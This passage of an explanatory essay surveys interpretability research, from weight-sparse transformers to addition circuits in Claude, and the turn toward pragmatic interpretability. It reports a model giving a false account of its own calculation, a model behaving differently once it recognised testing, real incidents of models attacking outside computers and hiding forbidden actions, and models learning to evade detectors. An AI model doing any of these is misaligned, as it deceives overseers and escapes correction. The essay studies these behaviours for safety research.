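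Gradient descent needs smooth changes, but choosing which variable to read is all or nothing. The network therefore starts by reading mixtures of variables, and a "temperature" setting gradually turns each mixture into a single choice. If two variables have scores of 2 and 1, an ordinary softmax gives them weights of 0.52 and 0.48 at a temperature of 10. At 0.1, the first variable gets more than 99.99% of the weight. The training procedure lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1, adds random noise to encourage exploration, and gradually switches from softmax to a function that can produce weights of exactly zero.

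They then extract the code in three steps:

1. For each attention head, check whether it copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest of the most recent numbers.
2. For each MLP, record its inputs and outputs and search for a formula that fits them.
3. Start from the output, ignore variables with very small weights, and substitute backwards until only the inputs remain.

One network learned to output 1 when exactly one of the last two bits is 1. If x is the current bit and y the previous one, its code amounts to

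v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y

After rounding, this simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which is exactly right for bits. The simplified formula is easier to read, but the longer code is the better algorithmic explanation because it follows the network's steps. When both bits are 1, the product xy in the formula is 1, while the network's intermediate value v is about 0.63.

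The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, while MIPS was perfect on 21. On the other four, they scored 99% on binary addition, 98% on balanced brackets, 67% on a division task and 2% on a physics task involving magnetism. They also worked on five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, which MIPS can't handle. The researchers left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, so these scores overstate how often the method would work on an arbitrary task.

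The design makes clear which variables each component reads, but it doesn't guarantee the descriptions of the heads or the formulas for the MLPs, which come from fitting sample runs. The researchers mainly checked the programs' outputs. Interchange interventions on variables such as v would also test the steps, and they would be easy to do because each variable has its own place in the network.

The restrictions also affect which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, a Discrete Transformer normally computes y + ReLU(x − y). A version without MLPs instead learned an attention head that copies the larger number. The extracted program may therefore be correct for this network without showing how an ordinary transformer would do the task.

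This design limits the computations a network can perform. A network whose MLPs read two numbers at a time failed to compute the parity of three bits, but succeeded when its MLPs could read three. The design's standard heads can't take averages, and combining information from many positions may require more layers as the text gets longer. The main experiments used sequences of ten items and networks with one or two layers, so they don't show whether the design could work for language.

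### Transformers with few connections

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are less restricted and can learn from real text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained them to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept over roughly the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

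The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other part of the model at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

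The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons and other single activations) and nine connections. An early MLP computes two values for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

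Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. One open bracket in 10 tokens and two in 20 both give an average of 0.1, so the circuit could treat a long nested list as a short flat one. The full model did make this error on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Extra open brackets in a comment also caused errors in the sparse model, as the team predicted.

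Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and a better model, but the team had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train new models is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

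The researchers therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's value for quote type and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

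Sparse weights don't guarantee that a circuit describes what the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. He then searched for circuits that perform a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

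The search also found circuits that follow the wrong rule. In a sentence like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. If the two people always have opposite genders, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. Drori searched for circuits 100 times on sentences with opposite genders and kept the 77 that performed well. Many of these circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences.

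Drori blames the method of searching for circuits, not sparse training. He also set activations outside the circuit to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. His results make a circuit's small size and good performance less convincing as evidence for it, but they don't undermine the bracket result in the same way, because Gao's team confirmed that prediction on the full model.

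A second follow-up doesn't start from a chosen task or circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places. For example, one weight mattered mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted". To pass, a function had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the function applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere could undo at most 25%.

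On new text, short descriptions reliably passed the test for 15% of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao's team and 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights still have no short description. A successful description covers only when a weight matters, and an algorithm must also include what the weight does.

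### Architectures that resemble an algorithm

Another approach is algorithm unfolding, in which engineers build one layer for each round of a known algorithm and then train the layers. Gregor and LeCun did this in 2010 with an algorithm that describes a signal as a combination of a few basic patterns.

For a simpler example, suppose we want to solve 5w = t by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. Each round computes

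new w = w − 0.1(5w − t) = 0.5w + 0.1t

The unfolded network has layers of the form aw + ct, with a = 0.5 and c = 0.1 at the start. For t = 10, three layers give 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the solution of 2. But training is free to change a and c separately in each layer:

| Layer | Original calculation | Original result | Possible trained calculation | Trained result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5w + 0.1t | 1 | t | 10 |
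| 2 | 0.5w + 0.1t | 1.5 | −w | −10 |
| 3 | 0.5w + 0.1t | 1.75 | −0.2w | 2 |

After training, the network gives exactly the right answer for every t. Its architecture still looks like three rounds of gradient descent, but with its new weights it no longer performs them. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the network has kept its generic interpretation as unfolded gradient descent but lost the specific one, which depends on the values of a and c.

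### Starting from an algorithm and staying close

Zhang and colleagues try to keep the specific interpretation by limiting how far training moves the weights. They tested this on texture classification, using an algorithm called the scattering transform. It compares an image with small wave-shaped filters, called wavelets, at several sizes and orientations, and records how strongly each responds. It then applies more filters to the results and averages over the image. The averages describe the texture without depending on exactly where each detail appears.

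The network starts with weights that carry out this transform exactly. The researchers first train only a simple classifier on top of it. Then they train all the weights, adding a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their starting values.

The team's theorem assumes a fixed limit R on this distance. It bounds the gap between a network's error on new images and its error on training images, with the training error measured more strictly. The main part of the bound is proportional to R/√M, where M is the number of training images, so halving R has about the same effect as using four times as many images. The theorem guarantees only generalisation, and doesn't prove that a network within distance R still carries out the scattering transform.

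The researchers therefore checked the filters after training. A wavelet's values must average to zero, and the typical fine-tuned filter stayed much closer to a zero average than filters trained from a random start. With a strong penalty, the filters' orientations and frequencies also hardly changed. These results are good evidence about the filters but weaker evidence about the whole network, because fine-tuning also allows it to combine channels that the original transform keeps separate. Interventions could test whether the later steps still use the same quantities.

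Staying close to the algorithm has a cost in accuracy. The table gives the share of test images each network classified correctly after using all the training data:

| Dataset | Original algorithm | Fine-tuned, strong penalty | Fine-tuned, no penalty | Same network, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 35% | 41% | 43% | 34% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 87% | 92% | 94% | 92% |
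| MinC-2500 (materials) | 41% | 50% | 57% | 55% |
| SuroTex (textures) | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The penalty lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points on three datasets and by seven on MinC-2500, whose images are the least like pure textures. A different network with fixed wavelets and more freedom to combine their responses reached 70% on MinC-2500. Starting from the algorithm helped most when data were scarce. With eight or nine training images per class on EuroSAT, the network with the strong penalty scored 63%, compared with 45% for a network with a random start.

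The method must start from an algorithm that already does a reasonable job, and nobody has one for most of what language models do. This is a bigger obstacle than compute, since these networks have fewer than three million weights.

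## Algorithmic explanations of large language models

Most of the networks described so far learned a single task, but a language model learns to predict all kinds of text, so the same weights have to handle arithmetic, rhymes and medical questions. Addition is a good test of how far algorithmic explanation can go in such a model because the task is simple and three groups have studied it closely, though each described the model's method differently.

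### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues mainly studied the open model Llama 3 8B, but also a larger Llama 3, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They swapped activations between arithmetic prompts and found that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where MLPs in the second half of the model compute the answer. Only about 200 of the more than 14,000 neurons in each layer did most of this computation.

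Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One might be active when the result lies between 150 and 180, and another when the two numbers are equal. An active neuron raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. No single neuron determines the whole answer, but many of them raise the score of the correct number. For 36 + 59, neurons for results in the nineties and neurons for results ending in 5 would both raise the score of 95.

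The researchers could assign about nine in ten of the important neurons to a type of heuristic. Switching off the neurons whose heuristics applied to a given sum reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of other important neurons. They concluded that the model neither memorises its answers nor runs a general algorithm.

One could still write the heuristics as an algorithm that checks every pattern, adds up the votes and chooses the highest total. But that algorithm would have thousands of rules, so it would barely be shorter than the part of the network it describes. The modular-addition networks also looked like a vote among neurons up close, and those votes added up to a short formula. The heuristics' votes could add up to one too.

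### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark argued for such a formula in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, they could describe much of the activation for a number *a* with nine values: *a* itself, and a cosine and sine

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, so they call this a generalised helix.

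"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposed that the models add with the clock algorithm, which combines the helices for two numbers into a helix for their sum. Each helix represents a number by its position on several circles with different periods and on a straight line. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 has steps of 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum, 342°, is the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on this circle, so a small error could turn 95 into 96. The circles with shorter periods prevent this because they place neighbouring numbers farther apart. The straight line separates 95 from 195, which have the same position on every circle.

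To test the representation, the researchers replaced activations with their fitted helices, which preserved most of the original effect. They could also describe the outputs of important MLPs with a helix for the sum. But they could not isolate how the MLPs turn two helices into one, a gap that Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition also had. The evidence for the helix is therefore stronger than the evidence for the clock.

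### Tracing one sum through Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. Anthropic had released the model in October 2024 and was selling it at the time of the study. The researchers used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues had developed on an 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing*.

The method gets around the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers train a replacement model, in which 30 million "features" take over the work of the MLP neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a meaning that people can recognise. For a given prompt, the researchers then:

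1. run the original model and copy its attention patterns into the replacement model;
2. add "error nodes", which make up the difference between the features' output and that of the real MLPs;
3. calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer;
4. drop the weak contributions and group features with related meanings by hand.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on that prompt. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test it by changing the features' activations in that model.

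To find out what the addition features do, the researchers recorded each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graph for 36 + 59 has two main pathways. One combines approximate sizes, adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other uses last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The researchers call the first of these a lookup-table feature, because the model seems to have memorised the table of one-digit sums.

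The pathways then combine to give the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, which is 95. This works whenever the rough estimate is off by less than 5, so the rough pathway doesn't need to be precise.

The same lookup feature was also active in text that isn't obviously about arithmetic. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, it helped the model predict the year of publication. The journal's volumes are numbered from 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if the feature looks up sums. This is good evidence that the feature takes part in addition and doesn't just respond to the digits in the text.

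The model also uses these features for intermediate results. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make the answer 9 more likely, but other features indicate that a multiplication remains, and the model answers 27. The researchers don't know how the model detects that a citation or a table of astronomical measurements requires addition.

### Whether the accounts conflict

| Account | Models | Main method | What it covers |
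|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J | Swapping activations and switching off neurons | About nine in ten of the important neurons fit a known type of rule |
| Helix and clock | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Fitting curves to activations and substituting the fits | Most of the effect of the number activations, but not how the MLPs combine them |
| Parallel pathways | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs and interventions | The main steps for the sums traced |

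The percentages and descriptions in the last column measure different things, so they can't rank the accounts.

In each account, the model handles rough size and last digit separately, whether through range rules and digit rules, long and short periods, or two pathways. None of the accounts includes a carry. They may partly describe the same activations at different levels of detail, since a feature for "ends in 5" could be one that is active near 180° on the circle with period 10.

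In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in its activations, and separate features cover successive stretches of the curve. Attention heads twist the curve to compare the count with the line's width. The curve and the family of features are both correct descriptions of the count, but the curve makes it much easier to understand how the model compares the count with the width.

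Researchers still disagree about how the model combines the two numbers. It might use a clock, which applies one rule to every pair of digits, or a lookup table, which has a separate entry for each pair. Disabling whatever handles 6 and 9 would make a lookup table fail only on sums with those digits, but it should make a clock do worse on many other sums too. The *Polymer* experiment is evidence that Haiku uses a lookup table. It isn't conclusive, because the replacement model was trained to have few active features at a time, which may have split a smooth rotation into what look like separate entries.

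Differences between the models can't fully explain the disagreement, since the first two groups both studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-J gets roughly a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, and those mistakes would be useful for comparing the accounts. Answers that are off by exactly ten would fit all three, because each account allows a model to get the last digit right and the size wrong. Mistakes that cluster on particular pairs of digits would favour heuristics or a lookup table.

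### Asking the model how it did it

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. When the researchers traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

Claude's reply was the kind of post hoc explanation that critics worry about. The method it described gives the right answer to every sum, so checking outputs would never reveal that Claude had used a different one. Part of the description matches the graph, since the lookup feature does combine 6 and 9 to get a 5. But the graph contains no carry, and the rough pathway estimates the whole sum without first computing the ones digit.

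Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written. It learned to add through whatever weight changes improved its predictions, so its method of adding did not have to match those explanations.

The graph is incomplete, so the model may compute a carry that the graph doesn't show. It also covers only one older model answering in a single word. When a model writes out a long sum digit by digit, it can read the carry it has written, and the text may then be part of its method. But a model's account of a calculation it did silently is weak evidence of the method it used, so asking the model is not enough to get an algorithmic explanation.

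### Intermediate steps in language and planning

Researchers have also used attribution graphs to find recognisable steps outside arithmetic. Haiku answers "Austin" when given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows one path from features for Dallas to features for Austin through features for Texas, and another that is more direct. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

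An algorithm that first finds the state and then its capital predicts this result. The experiment resembles an interchange intervention, except that the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. Some replacements that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly. The researchers also suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, which may produce activations that no ordinary prompt would. Grant and colleagues showed that a network with such activations can give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

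The poetry example provides stronger evidence. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" at the line break changed the last word. The same change at other positions had no effect, which makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. The researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the replacement model missed the features.

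In medical examples, the graphs were sometimes less clear. Haiku read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, which the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits another diagnosis it had represented. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, it suggested asking about chest pain, a good way to distinguish two possible heart conditions. The graph showed which concepts contributed to this answer, but the researchers couldn't tell from it whether the model had compared the two conditions or had just associated heart problems with chest pain.

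### What the graphs leave out

The most obvious gap is the error nodes, which carry the part of the MLPs' output that the features don't reproduce. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but keeping them in the graph at least shows how much the features miss on a given prompt.

The frozen attention patterns may hide more, because the main step in some algorithms, such as the copying program extracted from a small transformer, is finding the right place in the text. A graph built with fixed attention patterns could show that information came from that place but not how the model found it.

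Each graph also describes only one prompt. To find the algorithm for addition, someone has to compare many graphs or look for features that play the same role on many inputs, as the researchers did with the 10,000 sums. Pruning and grouping by hand simplify the graph further, and two researchers might group the same features differently.

Even a clear graph may describe the replacement model better than it describes Claude. The replacement was trained to give similar outputs, but it may produce them through a chain of features that doesn't exist in Claude, a problem the researchers call "mechanistic unfaithfulness". Their interventions only partly check for this. When they change a feature, they hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in Claude's actual answers.

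Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even for these, they say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The examples are good evidence that a commercial language model sometimes uses intermediate steps that people can identify, but they don't show how often it does.

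### More readable parts

Some researchers think the basic units are easier to interpret than people who build replacement models assume. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reconsiders the neuron he and Olah helped make famous, which responds to both cats and cars. Many people took such neurons as evidence of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. If that is right, researchers have to untangle the concepts before studying any circuit.

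Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks that problems with the old network's design and with the tools caused most of the confusion. After he made ordinary improvements to the design, without adding neurons or data, he found that at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

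As Cammarata acknowledges, the new figure depends on where one draws the line between one job and two. It also depends on how much weak activations count. If the figure holds up, it removes an obstacle to reverse-engineering, but identifying the parts is only a first step. Nikankin's team could also say what most of the important neurons respond to, and what they found was a bag of heuristics.

Researchers can also use other tools to look for intermediate values directly. Anthropic's Jacobian lens translates the activations in a middle layer into words, based on how small changes there would affect the model's later output on average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and gives less weight to groups with noisy readings. On their tests, it revealed the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.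 Such a lens might show "Texas" when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To learn how the model uses that value, a researcher would still need to change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

### The case for giving up on full explanation

Despite this progress, not everyone is convinced that a full explanation is a sensible goal. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. Nanda had led the modular-addition study that did much to encourage hope that this was possible. By then he was telling interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the programme was probably dead.

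*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement by the Google DeepMind team, argues that researchers should choose a practical problem, find a version of it in today's models (a "proxy task"), and judge their methods by whether they help. It also argues that researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

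Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at noticing when it was being tested. The researchers measured the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases. The researchers could not explain how the model recognises a test. Sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate way to find features and a forerunner of the replacement model's method, did no better than this subtraction.

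DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging progress mainly by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations. But nobody knew how small the error had to be for the autoencoders' features to be useful. The team learned more by testing the features on practical tasks. It had expected detectors built from them to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concludes from these results that the features are good for discovering something unexpected in a model, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

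The team also lists reasons why complete reverse-engineering still looks remote. Feature methods leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Models often compensate when researchers remove a component, so the measured effect may be smaller than the component's normal contribution. An attribution graph covers only one forward pass, but the algorithm of a model working as an agent extends over many, as the model writes long chains of reasoning, uses tools and reads the results.

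Google DeepMind thinks an additional researcher is more likely to do good elsewhere than on the ambitious work, and that ambitious projects should also have to prove useful on practical tasks. It doesn't claim that the ambitious work is useless or should stop.

### The case for continuing

Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose team trained the weight-sparse transformers, defends the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, which gives a little information with each printout and may mislead. A debugger shows the programmer several wrong assumptions at once. He thinks this matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example that a model is well behaved or that it is only pretending to be.

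He also argues that if nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. A method that is understood is more likely to carry over to a different kind of future AI, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

Gao also rejects the suggestion that ambitious work lacks a way to measure progress. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 completes sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and they didn't try to explain the MLPs. The sparse models from Gao's team handle tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about six channels and neurons. He hopes this will lead to a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, from which researchers would learn how to interpret GPT-2.

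The comparison favours the newer work, as Gao partly concedes, because his team trained new models to be readable while the earlier team explained an existing one. He also says that every current method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can devise, which he takes as a sign that there is plenty of room to measure progress. A sceptic could instead see those scores as a reason for DeepMind's decision, especially as the Alignment Research Center's 432-weight network is still unexplained.

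A reader of Gao's post questioned whether the goal makes sense. A model trained on much of human writing contains more detail than any person could hold in mind. Looking up only the relevant part for each question doesn't solve this, because one would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The reader saw little reason to call the goal ambitious if it is only to give better-supported answers than other methods do.

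Another reader argued in its defence that simple detectors may stop working. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a detector, they may teach it to hide what the detector looks for. Someone who understands what causes a behaviour could correct the cause, and might be harder to fool.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Both camps could accept this definition, but they disagree about how much knowledge is enough and whether success on current tasks is a good guide to success on future ones.

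The Sonnet example shows why the second question is hard. Subtracting an activation might stop a model from recognising a test, or it might change the model's behaviour in some other way. DeepMind itself calls this ambiguity a central difficulty. Knowing how the model recognises a test would help to resolve it, so the strongest example in favour of partial understanding also shows its limits. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* makes the related objection that DeepMind's approach doesn't explain how researchers would notice when a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. But an ambitious project wouldn't solve these problems either if it never produced a usable explanation.

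Some critics worry more about the effect on science. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, so asking for practical benefits within ten years would discourage such discoveries. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest improvements.

### Anthropic changes direction

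On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar move in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying models at other levels of abstraction.

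One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing down their steps. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants methods that inspect activations while a model runs. It also needs to investigate real incidents in which Claude and other systems have attacked outside computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model represented when it acted and what drove its decision.

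These reasons concern urgency and don't show that a full explanation is impossible. Still, the team that traced how a model computes 36 + 59 no longer treats complete decomposition as its main goal. Answering its new questions still requires some of the same evidence. An investigator who asks why a model covered up an action needs to know which steps led it to do so, and the addition example shows that the model's own account may be wrong. The explanation must get those steps right, but it can be much narrower than an algorithm for the whole model.
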